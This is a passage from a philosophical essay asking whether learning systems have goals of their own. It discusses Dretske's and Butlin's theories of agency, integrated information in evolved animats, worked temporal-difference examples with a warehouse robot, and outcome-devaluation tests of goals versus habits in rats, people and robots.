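The invasion game gives a second reason not to infer goals from flexible behaviour alone. The basic defender's memory contains arrows, moves and strengths, but nothing that represents an invasion or stopping one. Räz points out that the model contains no representation of reasons or intentions. The defender becomes good at blocking because the reward depends on it, so blocking can be described as a goal of the training rather than of the defender.

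### Two brains with the same score

*A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) compares simulated organisms that do the same thing with different internal wiring. These animats live in a small digital world where blocks fall from above, and they have to catch blocks one unit wide and avoid blocks three units wide. A single sensor reading is not enough to tell a block's width and direction, so the animats need to combine what they sense now with some trace of what they sensed before.

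Each animat has at most two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements between them, all simple on-off devices. Fifty separate populations started with no connections and evolved for 60,000 generations, as the program kept the better performers and randomly altered their genes. Thirteen populations produced animats with perfect scores. Six of these had evolved recurrent brains, in which elements feed back to one another, and the other seven had feedforward brains, in which signals run only from sensors towards motors. A feedforward brain can still hold a brief trace of the past, because a signal takes time to pass from one element to the next.

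The two kinds of animat are equally good at the task, but Albantakis argues that only the recurrent kind contains something that could have goals of its own. She relies on integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness with its own account of causation. The theory assigns a system a quantity, Φ, roughly the information about its own past and future states that the system loses when divided at its weakest point. If every part both affects and is affected by the rest, Φ is above zero. In a feedforward brain, at least one part is unaffected by the others, so Φ is zero. Albantakis calls the feedforward brain a cascade of switches with no natural boundary. In one of the recurrent brains, two hidden elements that constrain each other form a small unit with its own boundary.

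Without the theory, the experiment supports only the conclusion that systems can perform equally well with different internal structures. Because the animats score the same, their behaviour cannot confirm that the recurrent one is the better candidate for having goals. Albantakis concedes that a feedforward system with enough elements and time could in principle do any task. Evolution did favour more integrated brains in a harder version of the game that demanded more memory, but she attributes this to their needing fewer parts and connections. That advantage would favour them in evolution or engineering whether or not they have goals.

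Albantakis's view also gives little direct support to the argument from memory and learning. The animats do not learn during their lives. Evolution fixed their wiring, and Albantakis chose the task. An engineer could wire two elements into a loop and get a Φ above zero without any learning. The simplest projective-simulation network does learn, but its connections run only from arrows to moves, so its Φ is zero. Integration and learning are therefore separate conditions. Albantakis doesn't say that her animats have intrinsic goals, and she thinks such goals would need an enormous number of mechanisms.

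*When is an action caused from within?* (2019) addresses a narrower question about similar animats. It uses a formal account of causation to trace each action back through the events that led to it, some inside the animat and some outside. Researchers can use this to study how much an animat's internal states contribute to what it does. But even an action with a long chain of internal causes could serve a purpose that came from someone else.

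### Holding on to a goal over time

Many goals take more than one decision to reach. Someone who spends half a day assembling a bookcase makes hundreds of small decisions, and memory must somehow connect them.

*Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency*, a 2026 conference abstract, distinguishes two accounts of how memory guides behaviour. On the proximal account, which it attributes to reinforcement-learning models in neuroscience, every decision is about what to do next. Memory supplies facts and past outcomes, and a person building a bookcase keeps working because finishing it still seems worthwhile. On the distal account, which comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, people can decide now to do something later. Memory then also keeps the intention in place and protects it from passing temptations.

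The abstract's example is an unpleasant task due by Friday, where a stored intention might help. Suppose the task takes 10 units of effort, but whatever has to be done today feels twice as bad, so it counts as 20. Missing the deadline would be as bad as 100 units, and each day's delay raises the risk of missing it by 5 percentage points, which adds an expected 5 units. On Monday, doing the task at once counts as 20 and doing it on Tuesday counts as 10 + 5 = 15, so waiting looks better. The same comparison favours waiting on Tuesday and again on Wednesday, and the person ends up doing the task on Thursday. From Monday's point of view, that counts as 10 + 15 = 25, which is worse than doing it at once. If the person decides on Monday to do the task on Tuesday, and does not reopen the question, the total is 15.

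A defender of reinforcement learning could reply that people who do the task early may not have found it so burdensome, that they may have a higher-level policy that accounts for the growing risk, or that they may have learned to treat a whole sequence of steps as one unit. According to the abstract, all three replies are unsatisfactory because each still treats memory as a source of information for the next choice. This is a fair criticism of the models the abstract discusses, but it is less clearly a limit on learning systems in general. An engineer could give a robot a memory slot for intentions and a rule against reconsidering them before the due time, and training might lead a system to adopt something similar.

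*Memory and Commitment to Do* considers a Mr Shelby, who gets messages from his past self but cannot verify what that self wanted or decided. A note telling him to do something gives him a reason to think about doing it, but it does not carry over the commitment as a stored intention would, so he has to decide again each time.

Software agents that work over many sessions are in a partly similar position. According to *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026), their episodic memory is usually a store of past interactions that they search when making a decision, and it is still an open problem how strongly a recalled episode should influence their reasoning. This is memory of the proximal kind. An agent that reads in its files that it was halfway through a job has information about an earlier plan, but whether it continues depends on how its current policy treats such notes.

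A lasting commitment can make behaviour much more goal-directed, because it keeps many actions aimed at one outcome when the situation changes or something easier comes along. But a commitment can preserve someone else's goal just as well as the system's own. If the warehouse owner tells the robot on Monday to clear the loading bay by Friday, and the robot has a good memory for intentions, it will stick to the job all week, but the goal will still be the owner's.

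## Can learning turn a response into the pursuit of a goal?

An engineer could type in a trained program's weights by hand, or replace a learner with an enormous table that lists a response to every input, and the behaviour would stay the same. Anyone who thinks that only the learner has goals must therefore explain why it matters how the behaviour came about. The American philosopher Fred Dretske offered an explanation in his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*. He argued that learning can connect an internal state to a movement *because of* what that state carries information about, and that a system whose movements arise in this way acts for reasons.

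Dretske started from a worry about how to explain what people do. *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) describes a man called Fred who walks to the kitchen because he wants a drink and believes he can get one there. Neuroscientists could presumably explain the same walk by nerve impulses and contracting muscles, without mentioning drinks. The content of Fred's belief, meaning what it is about, would then seem to play no part in explaining why he walked. Dretske compares it to the origin of a brick from Hoboken, which has nothing to do with why the brick broke the window (quoted in *It Is What You Think*).

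### Triggering and structuring causes

Lockery and Stich explain Dretske's solution with a friend's garage door that opens by itself as the day gets warmer. The warmth bends a metal strip in a thermostat, the strip closes a circuit, and current reaches the motor. The rise in temperature is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is whatever led to the thermostat being connected to the garage door and not the furnace. The owner may have wanted to cool the house, let the dog out in warm weather, or play a joke. Dretske gives another example in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*. Moving a computer mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

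Dretske takes behaviour to be the whole process in which an internal state causes a movement. Neuroscience explains what triggers the process and how it unfolds. Reasons explain why the internal state causes that movement rather than another, so the two kinds of explanation do not compete.

To show how a reason could do this, Dretske distinguishes indicating from representing. One thing indicates another if the two reliably go together, as a wide fifth ring in a tree trunk indicates that the tree grew vigorously in its fifth year. (*Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (Ludwig, 1993) sets out Dretske's own, stricter definition, which requires that the sign make the thing it indicates certain under fixed background conditions.) Unlike a sign in this sense, a representation can be mistaken. Dretske explains this by saying that a state represents something when it has the *function* of indicating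 it, and a thing can fail to perform its function. The thermostat's strip has the function of indicating temperature because an engineer used it for that. Dretske wanted a source of functions that did not depend on an engineer's purposes, and he found it in learning.

### The bird and the red pellets

Butlin sums up the theory in three conditions. A type of output counts as action if:

1. the system has internal states that correlate with some feature of its environment;
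2. it learns to produce the output when it is in those states;
3. it learns this partly because the states correlate with that feature.

A particular output is then an action when one of those states causes it through the connection that learning set up.

Butlin's example is a bird whose visual system enters a certain state whenever a red pellet is in view. At first the state has no special link to pecking. While exploring, the bird happens to peck at a red pellet and likes the taste. After enough of these experiences, the state makes the bird peck. If the state had occurred at random, pecking at those moments would seldom have brought food, and the link would probably not have formed. So the state now causes pecking partly because it correlated with red pellets.

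According to Dretske, the state has now acquired the function of indicating red pellets, and the bird has something like a belief that there are red pellets in front of it. The bird can also be wrong. If someone scatters red beads on the ground, the state will occur even though there are no pellets, and the bird will peck at the beads.

A belief about pellets does not explain why the bird pecks at them instead of avoiding them. A bird that found them bitter would see them just as well but would not learn to peck at them. Dretske uses desire to explain the difference. As Ludwig explains, Dretske identifies a pure desire for an outcome with a system's tendency to build links of this kind when a movement produces that outcome. So the bird wants food in the sense that it tends to learn responses that have brought it food. The goal in this theory comes from the desire, which supplies the outcome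 that pecking can achieve or fail to achieve.

In *Can machines have desires?*, Tan defends a related view that draws on the philosopher Timothy Schroeder. On this view, to desire something is to be disposed to treat it as a reward, and something is a reward because it sets off a learning signal. To distinguish desire from pleasure, Tan cites a study in which heroin users in hospital pressed a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes for a dose of morphine that they rated as worthless, but did not do so for saline. The study is good evidence that people can want what they do not enjoy, but weaker evidence that wanting consists in a learning signal, because the lever pressing also fits the older idea that wanting is being motivated to act. If Tan's view is right, some reinforcement-learning programs already have desires.

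### Thermostats, flowers and artificial intelligence

A thermostat has an internal state that correlates with cold and switches on the heater. It fails Dretske's second condition because it never learned to do this. An engineer noticed the correlation and used it, so the structuring explanation depends on the engineer's beliefs and goals.

The scarlet gilia, a wildflower, fails for a slightly different reason. Its flowers change colour at the height of summer, so some state inside the plant must track the season and cause the change. Evolution, rather than a person, set this up by favouring ancestors in which the timing was useful. Nothing in this plant's own life connected the state to the colour.

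According to Butlin, Dretske (1993) argued in *Can intelligence be artificial?* that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because genuine intelligence has to be a product of learning and nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Butlin finds this odd, since Dretske's 1988 book had mentioned learning in connectionist systems, an older name for neural networks.

The conclusion does not follow from the three conditions. An engineer can write an update rule and let experience form the connections. Dretske could insist that whatever experience forms is by definition not artificial, but then his claim is about the word "artificial" and does not limit what a machine can come to do.

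In *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), McNamara challenges Dretske's reasoning by distinguishing between a system acquiring a new internal state that represents something and an existing state beginning to represent something. Because an existing state can begin to represent something, McNamara suggests, engineers could load a machine in advance with states "destined" to acquire particular, predictable content. For instance, an engineer might give the warehouse robot a detector for charging plates, knowing what the robot will come to use it for in its first week. If McNamara is right, a designer can foresee and even intend what a machine's states will represent, and those states can still guide its behaviour in Dretske's sense.

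### Why learning and not evolution?

Daniel Dennett objected in 1991 that Dretske had not explained why learning has to set up the connection, when evolution or design could do so instead. A second bird could hatch with the response to red pellets already in place because its ancestors ate red pellets and thrived. It would peck just as the first bird does, and its visual state would cause pecking because such states coincided with food in the past.

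A quick argument for the learning requirement is that thermostats and flowers would otherwise count as agents. Butlin calls this argument unsatisfying, and it relies on an intuition that Dennett need not share. Butlin adds that an agent should perhaps have some autonomy in Russell and Norvig's sense, or independence from the information that went into its initial form. He admits that a full justification would need more, and accepts Dretske's requirement for the sake of argument.

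The appeal to autonomy has some force. If red pellets turn bitter, the bird that learned to peck at them will stop, while the bird that hatched with the response may go on for life. But the first bird stops because it can still learn. If it had lost that ability after learning to peck, it would be as inflexible as the second.

Dretske's defenders can also point out that natural selection explains why there are many birds with the built-in response, whereas the correlation between the state and the pellets shaped the individual bird that learned. This difference is real, and the argument from memory and learning depends on it for the claim that a goal comes from the system's "own history". But it does not follow that only the learned response has a goal. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan treats both natural selection and learning as processes that select for some effects and not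 others, and she regards the results of natural selection as purposes.

### Does meaning do the explaining?

Dretske wanted to show that the content of a belief helps to explain behaviour. Ludwig objects that, on Dretske's account, a state acquires its content too late to do this. The bird's state *represents* red pellets only once it has come to cause pecking, so representing them cannot be why it came to cause pecking. The explanation is the earlier fact that the state *indicated* them. Someone might reply that mentioning the content is an indirect way of mentioning this earlier fact. Ludwig finds this implausible and wonders why people wouldn't then mention the earlier fact directly.

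Critics go further and deny that even indication is the structuring cause. Indication is a reliable connection, but the bird learned from a series of occasions on which the state and a pellet were present together. If an unreliable state had happened to coincide with pellets on all those occasions, the bird would have formed the same link.

Ludwig also argues that beliefs are too flexible for Dretske's model. Someone who believes that you have insulted him may return the insult, plot revenge or do nothing, depending on what else he believes and wants. A history that explains why a belief came to cause one movement does not explain the others. Dretske could say that learning recruits a state for a general role rather than for one movement, but Ludwig doubts that simple reinforcement could do this. In *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003), Carrie Figdor reports another common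 complaint, that Dretske explains why a type of state causes a type of movement but not each single act. She argues that his approach can be extended to single acts.

Lockery and Stich find that Dretske's sketch fits what neuroscientists knew about conditioning, since some brain activity tracks particular stimuli and stimulating certain brain sites produces particular movements. But they think his notion of representation, while useful in animal psychology, is a poor model of human thought.

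These objections weaken the theory more as an account of meaning than as an account of goals. The bird pecks now because earlier pecks brought it food, whether the state was linked to pecking by its content, by what it indicated, or by a run of coincidences.

### AlexNet and DQN

Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet, because the image classifier AlexNet meets them. After some training, a pattern of activity inside the network correlates with pictures of pandas, which satisfies the first condition. The network learns to assign a high probability to "panda" when that pattern occurs, which satisfies the second. It learns this because of the correlation, which satisfies the third. By Dretske's standard, labelling a panda is therefore an action, yet AlexNet doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. Butlin says it performs a function, as a heart does, without having a goal.

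He contrasts it with DQN (Deep Q-Network), a 2015 system that learned to play Atari video games at a human level. Its input is the pixels on the screen, its outputs are the moves available to a human player, and its reward comes from the score.

AlexNet learns from correct labels, while DQN learns only from rewards. DQN's moves also change what appears on the screen, whereas AlexNet's answer has no effect on which picture comes next. A move that scores nothing can therefore lead DQN to a position where much higher scores are possible, so to do well, it has to learn which moves are worth making for what they lead to.

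### How credit travels back from a reward

DQN keeps an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of how much reward will follow if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. After each action it compares this estimate with what it has since found out. The difference is called the temporal-difference error:

error = *R* + *γQ*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

*R* is the reward that has just arrived, and *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation. The discount factor *γ*, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The system then moves its old estimate part of the way towards the new evidence:

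new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × error

(Samuel's checkers program did something similar when it compared the score of a position with the backed-up score one turn later.)

Suppose the warehouse robot stands at a closed door with a charging plate behind it. Pushing the door gives no reward. Driving onto the plate then gives a reward of 10 and ends the trip. The learning rate is 0.5, the discount factor is 0.9, and both value estimates start at 0.

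On the first trip, pushing the door produces no reward and leads to a situation whose estimated value is still 0, so the error is 0 and the estimate for pushing does not change. When the robot drives onto the plate, the error is 10 − 0 = 10, and the estimate for that action rises from 0 to 5.

On the second trip, pushing the door still brings no reward, but it now leads to an action with an estimated value of 5. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate for pushing rises from 0 to 2.25. The estimate for driving onto the plate rises from 5 to 7.5.

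| Estimate after | Pushing the door | Driving onto the plate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trip | 0 | 5 |
| 2 trips | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 trips | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| many trips | 9 | 10 |

We can now add a weak socket next to the door. Using it gives an immediate reward of 1 and ends the trip, so the robot's estimate for it can approach 1 but never exceed it. By the second trip through the door, the estimate for pushing is already higher than 1, and in the long run the estimates are 9 for pushing and 1 for the socket. A robot that learned only from immediate rewards would use the socket forever, because pushing the door never gives one.

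However, the method depends on exploration. If the robot tries the socket first, its estimate rises to 0.5 while pushing stays at 0. A robot that always took the action with the highest estimate would never find the plate, so engineers make such systems try other actions some of the time. The discount also limits how many unrewarded steps the robot will learn to take for a later reward. With these numbers, it would eventually learn to take 21 unrewarded steps to reach the plate, since the first step would be worth about 1.09, but with 22 it would prefer the socket.

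### Butlin's amendment

On what Butlin calls the instrumental view, an entity is an agent if and only if it has come, at least partly through learning, to respond differently to different inputs, and the process that shaped these responses is sensitive to instrumental value. To be sensitive in this sense, the process must use information about how inputs and outputs lead to further inputs, and it must have the function of promoting a particular kind of feedback over a whole episode. Butlin also intends this as an account of goals, on which all and only agents have them.

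A system can meet the condition without the temporal-difference method. The R-Max algorithm records which situation tends to follow each action and how much reward each situation brings, then looks several steps ahead and picks the most rewarding sequence of actions. Monte Carlo control averages the reward that followed each action in each situation and favours the actions with the highest averages. It never represents where its actions lead, but where they lead still affects what it learns. R-Max is also a partial answer to Ludwig's point about flexibility, because what it has learned about one situation can guide many sequences of actions, including some it has never tried.

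A program that calculates the best route from a map its programmer supplied does not qualify, because it learns nothing. A program for a "bandit" problem generally does not qualify either, because its choices do not affect what it will face next. In such a problem, the same options are available every time, and the learner only has to find out which one gives the best reward.

By Butlin's standard, the defender in the basic invasion game is not an agent, however well it learns, because its move has no effect on which arrow comes next. The version that finds its way through a maze does qualify, because every step changes what it meets next. The bird is a doubtful case if it learns only that pecking at red things brings immediate food. Real birds can learn longer sequences, but the pecking example does not show this.

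*Content, intention, and explanation* raises a similar problem about how Dretske's theory applies to a series of actions that serve one goal. In some cases, which it calls chaining, the fit between an organism's internal structure and its surroundings is enough to hold the series together. The trained robot works in roughly this way, since the closed door prompts it to push and the sight of the plate prompts it to drive on. Butlin adds an account of how the chain came to exist, which is that the robot learned to push the door because pushing led to the plate.

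### How a history can set a standard

A goal needs a standard of success, and it is not obvious how past events could provide one. Butlin takes his answer from the selected-effects theory in the philosophy of biology, which holds that a part's function is the activity for which natural selection favoured it. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because earlier hearts pumped blood. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and a heart that thumps without pumping is malfunctioning.

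In 2018, Nicholas Shea named specific processes that create functions, among them natural selection and learning from feedback. He included learning because, like selection, it builds complex systems that can reliably bring about certain outcomes under varying conditions. Shea was responding to the many counterexamples philosophers have found to a simpler theory, which gives a function to anything that persists because of its effects. In one of them, a leaking gas hose stays unrepaired because the gas poisons everyone who tries to fix it, but hardly anyone would say that the leak has the function of poisoning people.

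Butlin draws a parallel between selection and learning. Selection changes which traits are common in a population, depending on how those traits affect the number of offspring organisms have. Learning changes a system's weights or dispositions, depending on the feedback its outputs receive. In both cases, the features that remain are there because of what features like them did before. So the weights that help AlexNet recognise pandas have a function. A goal requires more, because it sets a standard for what the whole system does over a series of steps. Butlin thinks only learning or selection that is sensitive to instrumental value can provide this.

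Tan mentions an experiment by the psychologist B. F. Skinner that tests the idea. Skinner gave caged pigeons food at regular intervals whatever they did, and some developed rituals, such as circling the cage. The circling persisted because food had followed it, but it had never *produced* any food, so a strict selected-effects theory would not give it that function. Yet it seems natural to say that the pigeon was trying to get food and was mistaken about how. Butlin's account can allow for this, because the pigeon's learning process has the function of securing food even when it picks up a false pattern. The standard of success then depends on what the learning process is for, and not only on what this pigeon's circling has achieved.

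The robot trained with a lamp above its charging plate is a harder case. All its successful trips ended at both the lamp and the plate, but only the plate gave it current. A historical theorist can therefore say that the robot learned to reach the plate, and that it fails if somebody moves the lamp and it follows. This standard does not depend on the engineer's opinion. However, anyone who wants to predict where the robot will go should say that it is heading for the light. Millikan concedes that it is often unclear exactly what selection or learning has selected for, but argues that the unclarity is local and usually narrow. Here, it might be unclear whether the goal is the plate, the current or the reward signal, but the lamp would be ruled out. Someone who identifies a system's goal by what its present policy would do in new situations will think that ruling out the lamp is a mistake.

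### Frozen systems, mimics and the swampman

Engineers often switch learning off once a system performs well enough. If agency depended on the *ability* to learn, a system that had not yet learned anything would already be an agent, and a frozen one would no longer be. Butlin instead looks at what causes each output. On his view, a reinforcement learner becomes an agent gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what it does, and it remains one after its weights are frozen. This fits his claim that history sets the standard of success. But it is harder to reconcile with the appeal to autonomy, because a frozen robot keeps relying on old information even when the plate has moved.

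Suppose an engineer records which move DQN makes on each screen and uses supervised learning to train a second network to make the same moves. Butlin says that this mimic is not an agent, although it plays exactly as DQN does. The moves are good because of what they lead to, but this affected only how the training data was produced. The mimic's own training rewarded it for matching that data, regardless of what its moves led to.

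Copying DQN's weights onto another computer is a harder case. The second machine has never learned anything, yet it would be strange if a working agent stopped being an agent when somebody moved its files. A defender of Butlin could say that the copy keeps the features that feedback shaped, just as offspring inherit genes that selection favoured. The copy would then have a goal because of what happened to a different machine, which fits poorly with the idea that a system gets its goals from its own history.

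Butlin applied the same test to the language models of 2022, such as GPT-3 and PaLM. They learned by predicting the next word of existing texts, and their guesses did not affect the words that followed. When such a model writes a paragraph, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, so choosing words for their later effects could be useful. But next-word training could not teach it to do this, and Butlin concluded that these models were not agents. He thought a chatbot could take instrumental actions if it predicted how users would respond, evaluated where the conversation might go and chose its words accordingly. His conclusion may not apply to newer models trained with more reinforcement learning.

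The hardest case for any historical theory is the swampman, a perfect replica of an adult human that forms in a swamp by chance. It walks, talks and reaches for a glass of water, but it has learned nothing. Butlin accepts that it would not immediately be an agent. Ludwig's objection to Dretske uses a similar case, in which you become convinced that someone, perhaps you, came into existence five minutes ago. Ludwig thinks you would still be willing to explain that person's behaviour by their reasons, and this is hard to deny when the person is you.

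Butlin's best defence is that he uses "goal" in a limited sense. His account is not meant to explain what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or how goal-directed behaviour in animals differs from habit, which experimenters test by making an outcome worthless. So the swampman could have water in mind without being subject to the historical kind of standard. But this defence also makes the account matter less, since many people who ask whether a machine has goals want to know about something more like having water in mind.

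An alternative account bases agency on the reasoning that immediately precedes an action. Butlin objects that this account would have trouble distinguishing AlexNet from DQN, since neither does much reasoning of this kind. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) proposes a different criterion, the ability to model what would happen if one acted in various ways. This criterion seems to reverse several of Butlin's verdicts. The swampman would be an agent at once, and a program that plans with a map it was given might be one too. DQN's status would be in doubt, because it learns values without a model of what follows each move.

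Butlin has since given such models a larger role. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), he still holds that reinforcement learners satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency, but adds that those that use a model to search ahead can reasonably be said to act for reasons. His more recent talk, *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, is instead about what it would take for an AI system to have experiences that feel good or bad.

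### A goal, or a goal of its own?

If Butlin is broadly right, learning can turn door-pushing from a mere response into a step towards a goal. Whether that goal is original is a separate question, as Dretske's account of desire shows. Before the bird learned anything about red pellets, it already tended to repeat whatever brought it food. Learning gave it a new way to satisfy a desire it already had. That desire is original in the sense used here, because it does not depend on the purposes of any maker or user, but so is the desire of the bird that hatched with the response.

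In the robot's case, the corresponding tendency consists of the update rule and the reward, and the engineer chose both. Through experience, the robot learned to value pushing the door as a means of reaching the plate, but nothing in the temporal-difference rule gave it a new end. If the plate goes dead while learning is still on, the estimate for driving onto it halves with every trip. The estimate for pushing the door stays at 9 for one trip, drops to 6.75 and 4.5 on the next two, and then approaches 0.

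Butlin's definition also involves the designer in another way, because it requires a learning process that *functions* to promote a certain kind of feedback. He says that forms of learning get their functions from natural selection or from design, and the robot's got its function from design. A defender of original goals could answer that a designer may supply the process without being the source of everything it leads to, or could agree with Dennett that natural selection did for people what engineers do for robots. Either answer needs an argument about designers that Dretske's three conditions and Butlin's amendment do not contain.

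## How can an experiment tell a goal from a habit?

A hungry rat that has learned to press a lever for food may be pressing in order to eat, or it may be pressing out of habit. In a habit, each pellet has strengthened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it, so the rat now presses whenever it sees the lever, and the prospect of food plays no part. Psychologists call an action goal-directed only if the animal performs it because of an outcome that it expects and currently wants. Both kinds of behaviour are learned, and they look the same while the rat is hungry and the food is good. The difference should show once the rat no longer wants the food.

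### Making the food worthless

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food, and gave them another kind whether they pressed or not. They then used injections of lithium chloride, which made the rats ill, to give one group an aversion to the lever's food and a control group an aversion to the free food (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005, *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*). When the rats got the lever back, it no longer delivered anything, and the rats with an aversion to the lever's food pressed less than the controls. The result was the same in another experiment, where the two foods alternated within each session instead of coming on separate days. A later check showed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

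The lever must deliver no pellets during the test. If it delivered them, even a rat pressing out of habit could taste a nasty pellet and learn to stop. Without pellets, the rat has to combine two things it learned on separate occasions, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now bad. The control group is needed because any rat will eventually press less when nothing comes out.

Balleine and colleagues report several experiments in which rats became ill once after drinking sugar solution. These rats pressed less in the test only if they had tasted the sugar again between the illness and the test. The researchers favour the explanation that the illness leaves a hidden association, and the rat discovers that it dislikes the sugar only when it next tastes it. They call this discovery incentive learning. In the 1990s, however, Robert Rescorla found that rats pressed less even without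 tasting the food again.

Balleine and colleagues suspected that the action's closeness to the food mattered. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence for sugar solution, pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, or the other way round. Eight rats got the injection straight after the session, and the other eight got it six hours later, when it does not put rats off the sugar. In a test the next day, the rats that had been ill straight away performed the action nearest the sugar less than the other rats did, but performed the earlier action just as much. A further experiment showed that tasting the sugar again reduced the earlier action too.

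Hunger works in a similar way. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues found that making rats less hungry had no detectable effect on their pressing unless they had already eaten the pellets in that less hungry state. A rat may therefore fail the test even though it presses to get food, because it has not yet found out that the food has lost its value. Dickinson and Balleine (1994) had earlier proposed, in *Motivational Control of Goal-Directed Action*, that hunger and thirst control actions through two processes, one of which works through cues the animal associates with the food.

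### What more training does

In 1982, Adams compared rats that had made 100 rewarded lever presses with rats that had made 500. After he devalued the food by teaching the rats to avoid it, only the rats with 100 presses cut back on pressing.

This result is a problem for the argument from memory and learning, because the rats with more experience behaved less as if they were pursuing a goal. The usual explanation is that the brain has a goal-directed system and a habit system, and that repetition gradually shifts control to the habit system. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) cite studies of brain damage in rodents as evidence that the two systems are separate.

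But long training does not always produce a habit. Rats that learn two actions for two different foods, and can choose between them, tend to stay sensitive to the value of the food. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that even after working for alcohol in at least 100 sessions, rats pressed less for it when they had just been drinking it.

The evidence in people is much weaker. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for snacks, some for one day and some for three, and then let them eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. The three-day group kept pressing for that snack, while the one-day group cut back. De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits through extra training, twice with Tricomi's task, and failed every time. In one attempt, 74 students learned to avoid electric shocks to either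 wrist by pressing a foot pedal. Some had two practice trials with each warning signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist, but the students with more practice were no more likely to keep pressing the pedal for that side.

*A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* nevertheless describes the effect of extensive training as repeatedly replicated in animals and humans. This overstates the human evidence, since two other teams have also failed to reproduce Tricomi's result. They suggested that the task creates habits so quickly that one day of training is enough.

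Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, think instead that many participants still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They replaced snacks with money, and devalued one outcome by making it cost the participant money. They analysed 107 students, of whom 55 had trained for one day and 52 for three. Most students in both groups behaved in a goal-directed way, and the amount of training made no difference. Those who did not behave this way were more likely to have misunderstood the new instructions. The researchers also reanalysed data from the two earlier teams, and found more habit-like behaviour where the devaluation had been less effective.

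If they are right, some people who failed the test were pursuing a goal that the experimenters had overlooked. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) warn more generally that subjects may represent a task differently from the experimenter, or may not share the preferences that its rewards imply.

### The same test for a robot

Suppose the warehouse robot can either press a lever that releases a fresh battery pack or use a weak socket. It has learned from experience that pressing the lever is worth 8 and using the socket is worth 3.

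A model-free robot stores just these two values. They came from rewards, but nothing in its memory connects the 8 with battery packs. A model-based robot stores what each action leads to and what that outcome is worth, and works out the value of an action when it has to choose:

value of pressing = chance of getting a pack × current worth of a pack

At first this comes to 1 × 8 = 8, and both robots press the lever. Then, in another part of the warehouse, each robot tries a pack and finds that packs are now useless, so the worth of a pack falls from 8 to 0. The engineer empties the lever and lets the robots choose again.

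The model-based robot calculates 1 × 0 = 0 and goes to the socket. The model-free robot still has its stored value of 8, so it presses. If it is still learning, with a learning rate of 0.5, each unrewarded press halves that value.

| Choice | Model-free value of the lever | Model-free robot uses | Model-based value of the lever | Model-based robot uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | lever | 0 | socket |
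| 2 | 4 | lever | 0 | socket |
| 3 | 2 | socket | 0 | socket |

A model-free robot that had never come across a useless pack would make exactly the same choices, because it learns to stop pressing only when the lever gives it nothing. If the engineer had switched learning off, the robot would never stop pressing.

*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* describes a simulated agent that earns a reward of 1 by pressing a lever and then entering the food tray. The food's value later changes to −1. Modellers consider whether a simulation can reproduce results from rats an important check on theories of how the brain arbitrates between habits and goals.

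The test does not show exactly how a robot chooses, though. The model-based robot switches at once only because the useless pack changed the value it assigned to packs. If that value had stayed at 8, the robot would have gone to the lever too, much like a rat that has not tasted the sugar again. A robot that acts on stored values can also pass if it has time to rehearse. With Dyna-style planning, two imaginary presses that end in a useless pack would lower the stored value of pressing from 8 to 2 before the test.

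### Does the model-free robot have a goal?

DQN, which plays Atari games, also acts on stored values. Butlin counts it as having goals, but by the standard of the devaluation test it has only habits.

One argument for the test is that the model-free robot uses no information about battery packs when it presses the lever. The number 8 would be the same if the lever had always released oil or opened a door, as long as the rewards had been equal. It seems odd to say that the robot presses the lever to get a pack if finding out that packs are useless doesn't change its behaviour.

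Butlin could reply that the robot's persistence looks like a mistake, and that the robot can only make a mistake if it is supposed to achieve something. The 8 is there because pressing used to bring useful packs. The robot also corrects itself after two presses, so over a longer period its behaviour *is* organised around the reward. A person who drives to her old office on the first morning of a new job acts out of habit, but she is still trying to get to work.

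The two views are partly compatible. The devaluation test is about what controls a particular action now, and Butlin's account is about what set the standard for that action. A system could have goals in his sense and still perform most of its actions out of habit.

### Measuring goal-directedness from behaviour

AI researchers have tried to measure how goal-directed a system is, instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It is based on the idea that a system is goal-directed to the extent that we can predict its behaviour better than chance by assuming it is pursuing some goal.

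To calculate MEG, a researcher first describes a possible goal with a utility function *u*, which gives each outcome a number. The next step is to predict how a system with that goal would behave. A competent system would nearly always choose the best action and a clumsy one would often miss it, so the prediction includes an adjustable number, *β*, for competence:

*P*(*a* | *s*) = exp(*β u*(*a*, *s*)) / sum of exp(*β u*(*a′*, *s*)) over all actions *a′*

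Here *P*(*a* | *s*) is the predicted probability of action *a* in situation *s*, and *u*(*a*, *s*) is the utility to expect from it. When *β* is 0, every action is equally likely. This formula assumes as little as possible about the system beyond how well it does, which is where "maximum entropy" comes from. For a single choice among *n* actions, the measure is
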